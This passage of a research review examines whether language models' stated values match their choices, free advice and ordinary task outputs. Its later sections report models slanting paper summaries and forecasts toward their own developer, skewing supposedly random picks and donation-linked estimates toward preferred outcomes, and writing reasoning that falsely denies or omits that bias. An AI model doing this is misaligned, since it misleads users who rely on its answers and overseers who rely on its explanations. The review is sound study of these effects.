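Suppose that each of ten broad values contains 30 narrow ones, and that a model's choices and text agree only about the broad ones. Both favour benevolence, for example, but whether empathy, compassion or love scores highest within it is unrelated in the two tasks. Averaging the 30 narrow scores keeps the part that the two tasks share and shrinks everything else. If the correlation over narrow values is r, the correlation over their averages is

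30r / (1 + 29r)

The same formula gives the reliability of averaged measurements. A correlation of 0.23 over narrow values, like the one for Gemma 2 9B, would become 0.90 over broad ones. Conversely, a correlation of 0.50 over ten broad values would correspond to about 0.03 over 301 narrow ones. Real profiles won't follow this pattern exactly, and the two studies differ in many other ways, but the higher figure in STONIC is not evidence that free answers match choices better than requested arguments do.

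Broad values are also less sensitive to differences in wording. If one labeller writes "empathy" where another writes "compassion", this counts as a disagreement under a narrow list but probably not under a broad one. But broad values can hide the conflict in a dilemma. Emma's friends may want to support her, and the news may also distress them. Benevolence covers both considerations, so we can't tell from a model's general preference for benevolence whether it will advise her to speak.

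Estimates based on only ten values are also less precise. Chance would typically move a correlation over ten values by about 0.33, compared with 0.06 over 301 independent values. This may be why the results for individual models vary so widely. Nair and Wang could test the effect of the list directly by sorting their 301 values into Schwartz's ten and recomputing their correlations.

### Free answers and requested arguments

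The models also wrote different kinds of text in the two studies. Nair and Wang asked for a list and scored a value by how early it appeared. Chetvergov and colleagues scored a value by how strongly a free answer supported it. Their prompt did not mention values, so the free answers are less of a self-report than the lists.

A free answer can also ignore one side of a dilemma or propose a compromise that neither option allows. For instance, the model might recommend that Emma tell only her closest friends. That answer may support both privacy and honesty, while a forced choice must favour one of them. The two profiles would then differ because the available options differed, even if the model's preferences had not changed.

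For these reasons, STONIC better shows whether a model's choices match its advice, at least when the advice is short. It shows less about how a model would argue for an action it rejects, which researchers can learn by asking the model for such arguments.

### Why models prefer their own answers

In the own-answer choices, a model chooses between its own answer and the dataset's option, so no value scorer is involved. A comparison counts as 1 if the model picks its own answer in both orders, −1 if it picks the dataset's option in both, and 0 if its choice changes with the order. All 17 models with enough data preferred their own answers, with averages from 0.51 to 0.93 and a median of 0.79. An average of 0.79 means a model picked its own answer in both orders in 79 to 90 percent of comparisons.

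A single profile could explain this, since the values a model expresses in its answer would also lead it to choose that answer. Models whose free answers are more similar to their ratings should then prefer their own answers more strongly. Among the 13 eligible models with both figures, the correlation is about 0.37, which could easily be chance with so few models.

The preference also has simpler explanations. The model's answer gives reasons, while many of the options only describe an action, so the model may just be choosing the better text, which people might prefer too. Or the model may favour a style it recognises or finds familiar.

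The data that Żatuchin re-analysed help to separate a taste for one's own text from a taste for model-written text in general. In that experiment, by Laurito and colleagues, five models wrote descriptions of products, papers and films. The same five models then chose between each of these descriptions and one by a person. Żatuchin modelled how often a model chose the machine-written text as

share = average + effect of the writer + effect of the chooser + γ (only if the writer and chooser are the same model)

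Each model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones in 77 to 95 percent of cases. The models preferred machine-written text in general, and any extra preference for their own text, γ, was small. The estimate of γ was 0.019, with a 95 percent interval from −0.008 to 0.046, and the test would almost certainly have detected an effect of 0.05.

But those descriptions presented the same facts, so the models had little to disagree about. Żatuchin found a larger γ of 0.148 in an experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which four models answered questions using one passage from a search and one written by a model. A model's own passage repeats the model's existing views, so preferring the passage is hard to distinguish from agreeing with it. STONIC's free answers have the same problem, because they contain both the model's style and its opinion of what to do.

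Recognition is also hard to separate from quality. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, asked models which of two texts they had written and, in a separate prompt, which was better. Models that more often identified their own text also more often preferred it, and differences in recognition accounted for 61 to 89 percent of the differences in preference, depending on the type of text. When the other text came from a stronger model, models tended to pick that text as their own. But recognition can apparently increase preference too. After St. Amand and colleagues trained three models to recognise their own writing, the rate at which the models preferred it typically rose by 25 percentage points.

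Models may also prefer their own text because it is familiar, since it consists of words they find likely. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests this with models that grade answers against a list of criteria, and reports that some self-preference remained even among the answers the graders found most familiar. This remaining preference was clear for coding problems and barely visible for health questions.

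*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) uses a control that would work well in STONIC. It takes cases where a model judged its own inferior answer against a better one, and replaces the model's answer with a similarly poor one from another model. The judges often chose the substitute too, which on average explained about 90 percent of the apparent self-preference.

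Chetvergov and colleagues already have free answers to the same situations from nearly all their models, so they could replace a model's own answer with another model's. If a model also prefers other models' answers to the dataset's options about 80 percent of the time, the result has little to do with its own values or style. If it prefers them mainly when they recommend the same action as its own answer, agreement about what to do more likely explains the result. The researchers could also have another model reword each answer without changing its advice. If the preference then disappeared, that would suggest it depended on style.

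## What changes when the answer format or the context changes

STONIC's comparison of choices with free answers depended heavily on the value scorer. Other researchers have kept a question or value conflict fixed and changed only the kind of answer they requested or the task in which it came up. Several compared a model's decisions directly, so errors in value labels can't explain their findings.

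### Two early studies

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the Political Compass Test. The test has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", and offers four degrees of agreement or disagreement but no neutral answer. Ten of the 12 earlier studies that gave language models this test had prompted the models to pick exactly one option. Without such a prompt, even the most compliant model gave a usable answer to only about three quarters of the propositions, and five models gave none or almost none. Of the 100 unusable responses that Röttger and colleagues read, 63 argued for both sides.

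They then compared multiple-choice answers with pieces of writing, such as a blog post that had to take a clear stance, using ten wordings of each prompt. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions when it picked an option but mostly disagreed with them when it wrote. Mistral 7B did the same for 23. No proposition changed in the other direction. Random answers would have produced changes in both directions, so the pattern suggests that the models have a general bias towards agreeing when they pick an option, or towards disagreeing when they write. Rewording the multiple-choice question was also enough to make GPT-3.5 contradict itself on 23 propositions and Mistral 7B on 14.

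Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They put about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to GPT-4o and open models of 34 to 70 billion parameters, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They measured how much each model's probabilities of supporting or opposing a topic changed when they reworded or translated a question, asked a related one, or requested an open-ended answer. The models were about as consistent as 165 people across reworded and related questions. Most models were somewhat less consistent when they wrote open-ended answers than when they picked from options. Yi 34B, for example, was 27 percent more consistent across related questions when it picked from options.

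Moore and colleagues compared models with people only on rewordings and related questions, so we don't know how consistent people would be across formats. On their measure, an undecided model that gives each answer a probability of 50 percent every time is perfectly consistent. That might be one reason base models scored better than instruction-tuned ones. On uncontroversial topics, "yes" meant support in 91 to 98 percent of the questions, so a model that always said yes would also have scored well on those topics.

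The two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different models. Röttger and colleagues compared formats for only two models, one of them the small Mistral 7B, while several models in the later study were ten times that size.

### Three explanations of a shift

When a model's answers change with the format, forcing an answer may have created a preference that the model did not have. The new format may instead have made different considerations relevant. For example, the model's answer might depend on whether an action is right in one prompt and on its effect on the reader in another. Or the model may have no stable order of preferences, so that almost any change to the prompt changes its answers.

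Only an unstable ordering would clearly support the format hypothesis. A change in the relevant considerations is compatible even with a single value profile, because a person with fixed priorities will also answer differently when different things are at stake. The explanations make different predictions, at least in their simplest versions:

| Experiment | Forcing created the preference | Different considerations became relevant | No stable ordering |
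|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat or reword the question in one format | answers vary where the model would otherwise stay neutral | answers stay the same | answers vary widely |
| Allow a neutral answer | the ranking flattens | most choices stay the same | the wording decides which questions get a neutral answer |
| Switch to another format | changes occur mostly where the model would stay neutral | many changes go in one direction | changes go both ways, about as often as after rewording |

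Repeating the question is the easiest of these tests. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) posed 1,613 dilemmas ten times each to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each dilemma sets two of Schwartz's values against each other. Mistral 7B and GLM4 9B changed their chosen action at least once in fewer than 1 percent of the dilemmas, but Qwen2.5 7B did so in 27 percent and Llama 3 8B in 29 percent. A single change in ten attempts counts, so any two runs would differ less often than this. When Du and colleagues shuffled the order of the options, Llama's choices matched its usual ones only 45 percent of the time, because it tended to pick the second option. If a model like this gives a different answer in another format, we learn very little about its values.

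A model can also give the same answers every time a prompt is repeated and still lack a stable ordering of values. Over ten repeats, Mistral 7B never changed an answer to a 40-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values. After small changes to the prompts, such as a rewording or a spelling mistake, it kept only about 21 percent of those answers. Researchers therefore need to vary the wording as well as repeat the prompt before they attribute a shift in answers to the answer format.

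*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) tests the effect of relevant information by comparing models' decisions with and without a text describing the consequences of each action. Three models for which the paper gives figures made the same decision both times in 84 to 88 percent of roughly 100 dilemmas. Some of the changed decisions may be sensible reactions to the new information, and others may be noise.

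### Neutral answers and compromises

Chiu and colleagues found little agreement between models' stated and revealed rankings of 16 values, but they forced a choice in both tasks. *Mind the Gap* repeats the comparison for 24 models and adds two answer options, "equal" and "it depends".

When the prompt asked which of two values mattered more in general, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48 and 100 percent of the time. Stated rankings based only on the remaining answers, which did pick a value, matched the forced choices in 3,000 dilemmas much better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Much of the original mismatch may therefore have come from forcing models to rank values when they had no clear preference between them. The new wording could also have contributed to the improvement, since the comparison with neutral answers used a new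 set of five question templates.

Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models. Several models answered "equal" or "it depends" in most of the dilemmas, and some Mistral models did so in nearly all of them. Their revealed rankings then depended on the few remaining choices, which provide little evidence about most pairs of values. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that the models' stated and revealed preferences conflict.

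Mazeika and colleagues had used forced choices to estimate how much models value lives in different countries. To test this, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared every pair of countries in both directions, once on a four-point scale without a neutral answer and once on a five-point scale with one. The countries formed a hierarchy on the four-point scale but received much more similar scores on the five-point scale.

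Forcing a choice may have created the hierarchy, or it may have revealed slight preferences that a model doesn't report when it can avoid choosing. To tell these cases apart, researchers could take the pairs on which a model stays neutral and force a choice many times, in different wordings and with the countries in both orders. If the model keeps choosing the same country, it has a weak preference. If its choice changes with the order or the wording, the forced answer created the preference.

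Neutrality can also be a habit from training. In 95 percent of the unusable responses that Röttger and colleagues sampled, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, typically because it was an AI. Such a statement is weak evidence that the model has no preference, especially when the same response goes on to argue for one side, as 22 percent did.

Sometimes a model clearly prefers an option that the question does not offer. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) adds a compromise and a reframed option to the two original actions in each dilemma. Most of the fifteen models picked the compromise most often, and so did people. When dilemmas like these offer only the two original actions, the model's answer is often its second choice.

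### Advice to a user

*Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) tests behaviour closer to ordinary use. Its system, ConflictScope, takes a list of values and generates scenarios in which two of them conflict. One language model writes a message as a user in that scenario, and the model under test replies freely. ConflictScope then uses the replies to rank the values. Compared with multiple-choice answers, the replies gave less support to protective values, such as harmlessness, and more to personal values, such as the user's autonomy.

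A shift in a consistent direction is hard to explain by an unstable ordering of values. The same preferences may lead to different answers because a user's message contains a request, which models learn to meet, while in a multiple-choice question the model judges the situation from outside. However, some of the shift could come from how ConflictScope measures it, since it has to infer which value the model favoured in a free reply but not when the model selects an option.

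The direction of the shift isn't settled either. In STONIC, self-direction, the closest of Schwartz's values to autonomy, ranked first in choices but fifth in free answers. STONIC's free answers were given in response to a description of a situation rather than a user's request, and they were scored on different values. Running both kinds of prompt on the same dilemmas with the same scorer would help settle the question.

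The form of a question can change what a model appears to value. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The utilitarian answer is to divert it, because that saves more people. Earlier work had found that GPT-4o gave fewer utilitarian answers than the reasoning model o1-mini. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) tested four OpenAI models with several wordings of the prompt. He found that GPT-4o often refused to answer when the prompt asked "Should I...?", and that these refusals accounted for its low utilitarian rate. When the prompt asked whether diverting the trolley was morally permissible, all four models tended to give the utilitarian answer.

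The original figures did not show that GPT-4o objected to sacrificing one person for five, because refusing to advise is different from opposing diverting the trolley. The two questions also differ in meaning, because an action can be permissible without being what someone should do. The result is therefore good evidence that refusals can distort a measurement, but weaker evidence that GPT-4o has unstable values.

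### Professed values and actions

Psychologists use the term value-action gap for cases where people endorse a value but don't act on it. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, looked for such a gap in seven models. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work or religion, and 56 of Schwartz's more specific values, which gave 7,392 cases. In each case, a model stated how far it agreed with the value and, in a separate prompt, chose between two actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. The paper's main measure of how well the stated values matched the chosen actions was an F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match. Scores ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o mini. The larger GPT-4o averaged about 0.49.

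These scores make the gap look wider than it is. The F1 score ignores every case in which the model endorsed the value both times, and those are most of the cases. The two answers conflicted in only 14 to 19 percent of cases. But that figure makes the models look too consistent, because a model that endorses nearly everything will often give matching answers by chance. The printed figures imply that GPT-4o mini's answers matched in about 85 percent of cases, compared with about 71 percent by chance, and that GPT-3.5 Turbo's matched in 81 percent, compared with 78 percent by chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo apparently chose the action expressing the value about 97 percent of the time, whatever it had said about the value.

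Some of the conflicts also depend on how Shen and colleagues translated values into actions. In a case about work in India, a model disagreed with the value "social power" but chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines. That action sounds like competent management, without the domineering tone of "social power" as an abstract value. The model may have been judging two different things, and if so, the conflict doesn't show that it failed to act on its values.

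*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) uses written advice instead of a choice of action. Its dataset, DAISY, contains 4,941 dilemmas in which someone seeks guidance. For each dilemma, a model stated whether the advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values. In a separate prompt, the model wrote the advice, and GPT-4.1 models labelled the values in it. Asking about values for each dilemma is better than asking which values matter in general, because the stated values and the advice then concern the same situation.

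Rakshit and colleagues compared four models on about 500 of the dilemmas and tested GPT-4o on the full set. The models' F1 scores, averaged over the three possible positions, ranged from 0.44 to 0.48, while random labels would score about 0.30. When the models reasoned in four steps before giving advice, the score fell for three of them and rose for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-4o often mentioned stimulation, power and achievement in its reasoning and then left them out of its advice.

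Rakshit and colleagues call this "pseudo-deliberation", but leaving out a value can be the right result of deliberation. An adviser may consider whether a job would bring status, decide that status matters little to the person asking, and not mention it. The scoring also treats omitted values as neutral, so it counts a mismatch when a model says its advice should encourage achievement and then writes a short reply about something more urgent.

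The mismatch looks smaller on their other measure. GPT-4o's average distance between stated and expressed values was 0.17, on a scale where 1 means opposite positions on every value. At least two thirds of the labels therefore matched, although many of the matches may be values that were neutral both times. The results are good evidence that stated values don't determine the content of advice, but they don't show that models usually advise against their stated values.

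### Posts, essays and news articles

Most of these experiments change the answer format. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) always had the model choose between two options, but changed the task around the choice. The model had to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, or with no task at all. It could reason at some length before choosing. The study tested five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and collected more than 1.2 million choices.

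In one experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had the models compare 15 countries on six traits. Four were subjective, such as which country has "better vibes", and two had objective indicators, such as life expectancy. They asked each question 20 times in both orders and tested whether the models' choices differed between two contexts. The choices differed significantly in 37 percent of the comparisons. To see how much of this was noise, they repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with reworded prompts and with different temperatures. For that model, changing the context produced significant differences in 37 percent of comparisons, compared with 10 percent for rewording the prompts and 5 percent for changing the temperature, which is what chance alone would produce at the usual threshold.

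This design is unusually good at ruling out an unstable ordering as the explanation, because it compares the effect of context with the effect of rewording. All five models also shifted in the same ways, ranking countries in the Global South higher than usual when they wrote a vlog script and countries in the Global North higher when they had no task. Forced choice alone can't explain these differences, since the models had to choose in every context.

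In another experiment, Trhlik and colleagues fitted utilities to choices among 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money and the shutdown of an AI system. The broad ordering hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but the outcomes range from nuclear war to receiving a dollar, which almost any sensible model will rank the same way. Among the outcomes about human lives, the average correlation was 0.88, and it fell to 0.71 for the two contexts that differed most. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script and for none in the other contexts.

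The ratio between two utilities gives an exchange rate, such as how many lives in one region are worth one life in another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five exchange rates was 2.47 times the lowest. Part of this gap is noise, because the highest of five imprecise estimates will always exceed the lowest, and ratios become erratic when a utility is close to zero. The rates from two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55. A comparison with reworded prompts, like the one for countries, would show how much of that difference is due to context.

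Trhlik and colleagues do not separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it predicts the user expects. A model that writes a Reddit post may choose what a typical Reddit user would say, even if that differs from its own preference. Researchers could test this by asking the model, in the same context, both what the post should say and what it would recommend itself. If the post changes but the recommendation does not, the model has adapted to its audience and may well have kept the same preference ordering.

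On the utilities, the prompt without a task differed from the other contexts more than any except the Reddit post. This result poses the biggest problem for comparing choices with arguments, because Nair and Wang's forced choices had no surrounding task and may not represent how a model would choose while writing an essay or advising a user.

### The case for stable values

Those who think models have stable values can point out that many of the best-known failures involve questionnaires or small models. Choices between pairs of options are much more consistent. According to Trhlik and colleagues, the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues measured remained stable when the questions were translated into seven languages, when the wording and option labels changed, and when unrelated text was added. In Kerche and colleagues' study of places, GPT-4o mini gave consistent answers in 97 percent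 of cases when the two options swapped positions.

Political tests also give some evidence that models' leanings are stable. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Rozado's finding that models lean in the same political direction across different tests. Even in the study by Röttger and colleagues, both models stayed on the libertarian left in all ten wordings, although their exact positions moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test.

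These results are strong evidence that models' choices are not mostly random. But they come almost entirely from tests with fixed options, so they can't show that models' choices and arguments express the same values.

The defenders also reply that people are inconsistent. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) note in *Alignment Revisited* that people's reported preferences often differ from their real choices, and Shen and colleagues cite research on the gap between values and actions in waste recycling. We don't usually conclude that a person who believes in recycling but throws a bottle in the wrong bin has no values. By the same standard, a mismatch between a model's statements and its choices does not show that it has no value profile.

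The comparison with people is limited because people often have to give something up to act on a value. Recycling takes time, and honesty can end a friendship. A model that selects one of two described actions gives up nothing of this kind, so effort and temptation can't explain why its selection differs from its stated values. Training may produce a similar gap, for instance if a model learns to please the user in conversation but to sound principled in a questionnaire. Even then, a developer would be wrong to rely on the questionnaire.

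A fairer comparison would give people the same tasks as the models. People could choose between two actions in a dilemma and, some weeks later, write advice to a friend facing the same dilemma. If their advice differed from their choices about as often as a model's does, a mismatch of that size would not be a reason to deny that the model has stable values. If people were much more consistent, the defenders would need another explanation for the models' behaviour.

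## Do measured preferences carry over into tasks that do not ask about values?

Most requests to a chatbot are for ordinary tasks, such as writing a summary, an estimate or an essay, and the values a model reveals in forced choices may or may not influence how it does them. Two papers from 2026 report nearly opposite results. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' preferences slant their answers to factual questions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports that models' clear preferences in pairwise choices had no detectable effect on the quality of their writing.

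### Paired prompts

Value leakage occurs when a model's values influence an answer against the user's explicit or implied wishes. To detect it, Betley and colleagues write prompts that differ only in a detail, such as a company's name, that the model might care about but that should not affect the right answer. They sample many responses to each version. If the answers differ systematically, the changed detail must have caused the difference. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between two profiles.

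Nobody can tell from a single response whether it was biased, so Betley and colleagues estimate the share of biased responses. They assume that a biased response always favours the outcome the model prefers and that the other responses follow the baseline. This gives

share biased = (share favourable with the detail − baseline share) / (1 − baseline share)

For example, if 50 percent of responses favour an outcome at baseline and 90 percent do when the model has a reason to care, the estimate is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 80 percent.

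They also check whether a user could find out about the influence. Another model classifies each response's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, by whether it admits a bias, mentions a possible one, says nothing about bias or denies it. They then calculate the minimum number of false denials by assuming that as many of the biased responses as possible are ones without a denial. Suppose that 90 of 100 responses favour the preferred outcome and an estimated 80 are biased. If 30 of the 90 admit a bias, 10 mention a possible one, 20 say nothing and 30 deny it, then at most 60 of the biased responses contain no denial, so at least 20 of the denials must be false.

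### Research on changing jobs

In Job Offer, the task closest to argument generation, a research engineer at one AI company has an offer from another. The work there is much less interesting, but the pay is slightly better and the job includes leading a small team. Friends have told the engineer that, according to research, people should focus almost entirely on doing interesting things. The engineer asks whether this is true and wants only the names of relevant papers, with two-sentence summaries. Betley and colleagues used every ordered pair of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as the two employers.

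An AI judge scored each summary from 0 (definitely argues for staying) to 100 (definitely argues for leaving). All the Claude models presented the research as more favourable to leaving when Anthropic had made the offer than when the engineer worked at Anthropic. OpenAI's models did not favour OpenAI, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google.

Claude Fable 5's responses illustrate how the slant arises. Some cite a 2001 article by Wrzesniewski and Dutton on "job crafting", which argues that employees can reshape their work to make it more meaningful. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50 percent of responses when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15 percent when Anthropic was the current employer. Its summaries of the article also differed, averaging a score of 60 in the first case and 53 in the second. In one summary, it wrote that crafting can't rescue a fundamentally mismatched role (a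 score of 20), and in another it suggested that a team lead has more freedom to do it (75).

A preference can therefore influence both which considerations a model includes and how it presents them. Nair and Wang's argument profile would not capture the influence on which considerations a model includes, because it excludes responses that do not mention a value.

Most models mentioned a possible bias in less than 1 percent of responses. The exception was Claude Fable 5, which mentioned a conflict of interest in 55 percent of its answers when Anthropic had made the offer and in 6 percent when Anthropic was the current employer. These disclosures are useful to a reader, but they don't show that the choice of papers has changed.

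The evidence that models slant their summaries towards their developers is stronger than the evidence that they do so because they favour them. Betley and colleagues infer each model's preference from the summaries it is supposed to explain, rather than measuring it beforehand and using it to predict them. They acknowledge the risk of attributing the wrong value. Claude might instead believe that a dull job at Anthropic is easier to make meaningful than a dull job elsewhere. If GPT and Gemini models also slanted their summaries towards Anthropic, such a belief would be the better explanation, since those models have no obvious reason to be loyal to Anthropic.

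### Picking an activity at random

Choosing Activities avoids this circularity because the preferences come from a separate conversation. Betley and colleagues had models rate 100 leisure activities in Los Angeles from 0 to 100. In a new context, they posed as a group of friends who could not agree and asked the model to pick one of two activities completely at random. Each model made 10,000 picks.

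GPT-5.5 picked higher-rated activities more often, with a correlation of 0.82 between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it. Ratings would not predict random picks. All the tested models showed some bias except Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at their highest reasoning setting.

The correlation of 0.82 could reflect a small bias or a large one. Each activity appeared in about 200 pairs, so chance would typically move its selection rate by about 3.5 percentage points. To produce this correlation despite the noise, the underlying selection rates would have to vary by at least about 5 points around 50 percent. They could vary much more, but a high correlation alone does not show that GPT-5.5 nearly always picked its favourite.

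Betley and colleagues then gave the models a source of randomness. With a tool that reported the current time to a millionth of a second, GPT-5.5's correlation fell to 0.53. The model often chose its rule for turning the time into a choice after seeing the time, instead of deciding in advance that, for example, an even last digit meant the first activity. Claude Opus 4.7 did the same when choosing between climbing Mount Baldy, which it had rated 73, and bottle service at a nightclub, which it had rated 20.5. It used one rule when that rule led to the mountain and a different one when the first would have led to the nightclub. A coin-flip tool, which leaves less room for interpretation, reduced GPT-5.5's correlation to 0.14.

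The models' responses rarely mentioned that their preferences had influenced the pick. Most described the pick as random or noted only that a language model cannot be perfectly random.

The ratings may partly reflect what a model thinks is good for users. Betley and colleagues collected separate ratings of each activity's benefit to users and found that the models' own preferences usually explained their picks better. But the two sets of ratings were highly correlated, so the study could not rule out perceived benefit to users as the explanation. The rating and picking tasks are also similar. A model that rates hiking highly and then picks it has only carried a preference from a rating to a choice, much as the models in STONIC did. The new finding is that the preference affected the choice even though the user had asked the model to ignore it.

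### Forecasts, estimates and effort

In the other tasks, leakage also affected numerical answers. In AI Bubble, a user considering an investment in an AI company asks for the probability that the AI bubble will pop within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more pessimistic when the user mentioned Google. Because a model could reasonably interpret this question as partly about the company, Betley and colleagues tried another version, in which the company is only tagged in a tweet and the question is whether any company will reach human-level AI with language models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave answers more favourable to Anthropic.

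In Donation Bet, a user asks for an estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and adds that money will go to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Half the prompts reverse the rule. The threshold is the model's own median estimate without a bet, so a model unaffected by the bet would send the money to the good cause half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates that sent it there about 90 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58 percent.

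Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stated in their reasoning that they were aiming for the good cause. Claude models usually claimed to ignore the bet. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million spots, then revised its assumptions several times, insisting that it was being honest, until it reached 36 million, below the threshold of 40 million. The model may have intended to be accurate and been unable to detect its own bias. Even if so, its explanation was a poor guide to what had influenced the estimate.

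Betley and colleagues also ran an exploratory test in which models had to complete a money transfer. Models put more effort into the transfer when they favoured the recipient. This suggests that preferences can affect how hard a model works as well as what it says, though the researchers treat the finding as preliminary and leave it out of their main results.

The differences between developers' models do not provide a reliable ranking. Betley and colleagues developed most of the tasks by trying them on Claude, so the selection probably makes Claude look worse than its competitors. A low score is also ambiguous, since GPT-5.6 may be better at keeping its values out of an estimate or may care less about where the money goes.

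### Preferences as incentives

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests whether a model will do better work for an outcome it prefers. Seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, repeatedly chose between two outcomes from the same group. The four groups were saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and political policies. Utility models fitted to some of these choices predicted the rest correctly 94.4 percent of the time on average, and never less than 88.9 percent.

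The rankings were mostly sensible. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, reports that the models preferred saving elephants to saving cockroaches, but that they also valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more highly than people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims more highly than Christians. Such preferences could have serious consequences if they influenced ordinary work.

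The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated texts from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, a model wrote one entry when the promised outcome came from the top third of its own ranking and another when it came from the bottom third. Three AI judges, who did not see the promised outcomes, compared the two entries in both orders.

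| What differed between the two prompts | Entry expected to be better | How often it won |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome at stake | higher-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | with the appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "world-class" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome or none | no outcome | 59.5% |

The result for outcomes is indistinguishable from chance, with a 95 percent interval from 48.7 to 53.6. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant effect. The appeal to make an effort had a significant effect in 25 of them, so the tasks left room for improvement and the judges could detect it.

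The overall estimate is precise enough to rule out an average advantage of more than about 4 points. Estimates for individual models are less precise. Each combination of model and task had about 300 comparisons, and after the correction for multiple tests, the preferred side would have had to win about 59 percent of them for the result to count as significant. The tests could therefore have missed a modest effect in one or two models.

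The researchers also checked more mundane explanations. Larger differences in utility did not produce larger differences in quality, and letting the models reason before writing essays did not help. Even for the outcomes they valued most, the models produced no better work than in a competition with nothing at stake.

The results for harmful outcomes complicate the conclusion, because they show that what is at stake can affect quality. When winning would fund something harmful, the models wrote worse entries, especially grant abstracts, where the harmful side won only about 30 percent of the time. The researchers chose these outcomes themselves, expecting that training had taught the models to avoid them, rather than taking them from the models' rankings. The drop in quality might come from a general habit of resisting harmful requests. Alternatively, a strong enough preference might affect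 quality, and the difference between saving one group and saving another might be too weak to do so. Adding harmful outcomes to the pairwise choices would help decide between these explanations. If the fitted utilities then predicted how much the quality drops, the gap between utilities and behaviour would be narrower than the paper's title suggests.

The experiment measured how well the models wrote, not which values their writing favoured, so it didn't directly test whether their choices and arguments express the same values. A model that would rather save elephants than cockroaches has no reason to argue differently in an essay on an unrelated topic. The result shows that preferences of this kind don't act as rewards, but a model could still favour its preferred values whenever the topic gives it an opportunity.

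### Donation advice and other help

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested both kinds of influence with the same preferences. Five unnamed frontier models compared 72 potential donation recipients in every possible pair and also ranked 36 of them directly. The two methods agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

The models' measured preferences predicted their advice about donations well. In separate prompts, the models advised a user on which of two recipients should get a donation, and the rankings implied by this advice correlated with the models' preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

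But the two tasks are almost the same, because the model sees the same pairs and answers a similar question, once about its own preference and once on the user's behalf. The advice agreed with the pairwise preferences more closely than the two measures of preference agreed with each other. Both answers might also come from a judgement that one recipient does more good, in which case recommending that recipient is just sensible advice. The prompt acknowledged that the decision was subjective, and Slama and colleagues point out that this may have given the models implicit permission to use their own preferences.

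The models more often refused to give advice about recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. When three of the models refused advice about the quarter of recipients they ranked highest, they explained 96 to 99 percent of the refusals by saying the decision was a personal one. For the quarter they ranked lowest, they gave that reason in only 51 to 61 percent of refusals and appealed to neutrality much more often. This is some evidence that a preference measured in choices predicts the reasons a model writes. The effect may not be direct, because a controversial organisation could both rank low and give a model more reason to stay neutral.

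Slama and colleagues then had the models answer yes-or-no questions about short passages from BoolQ, a reading test. They told the models that correct answers would help the user win money for one of the recipients. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the recipient, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64 between preference and accuracy. The correlation was −0.24 for a third model, and the other two showed no significant relationship.

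Despite the correlation of 0.64, that model's accuracy rose only from 88.9 percent for its least preferred recipients to 89.5 percent for its most preferred. Even tiny differences are detectable with more than 9,000 questions per recipient, but the preference would hardly ever change the answer a user gets.

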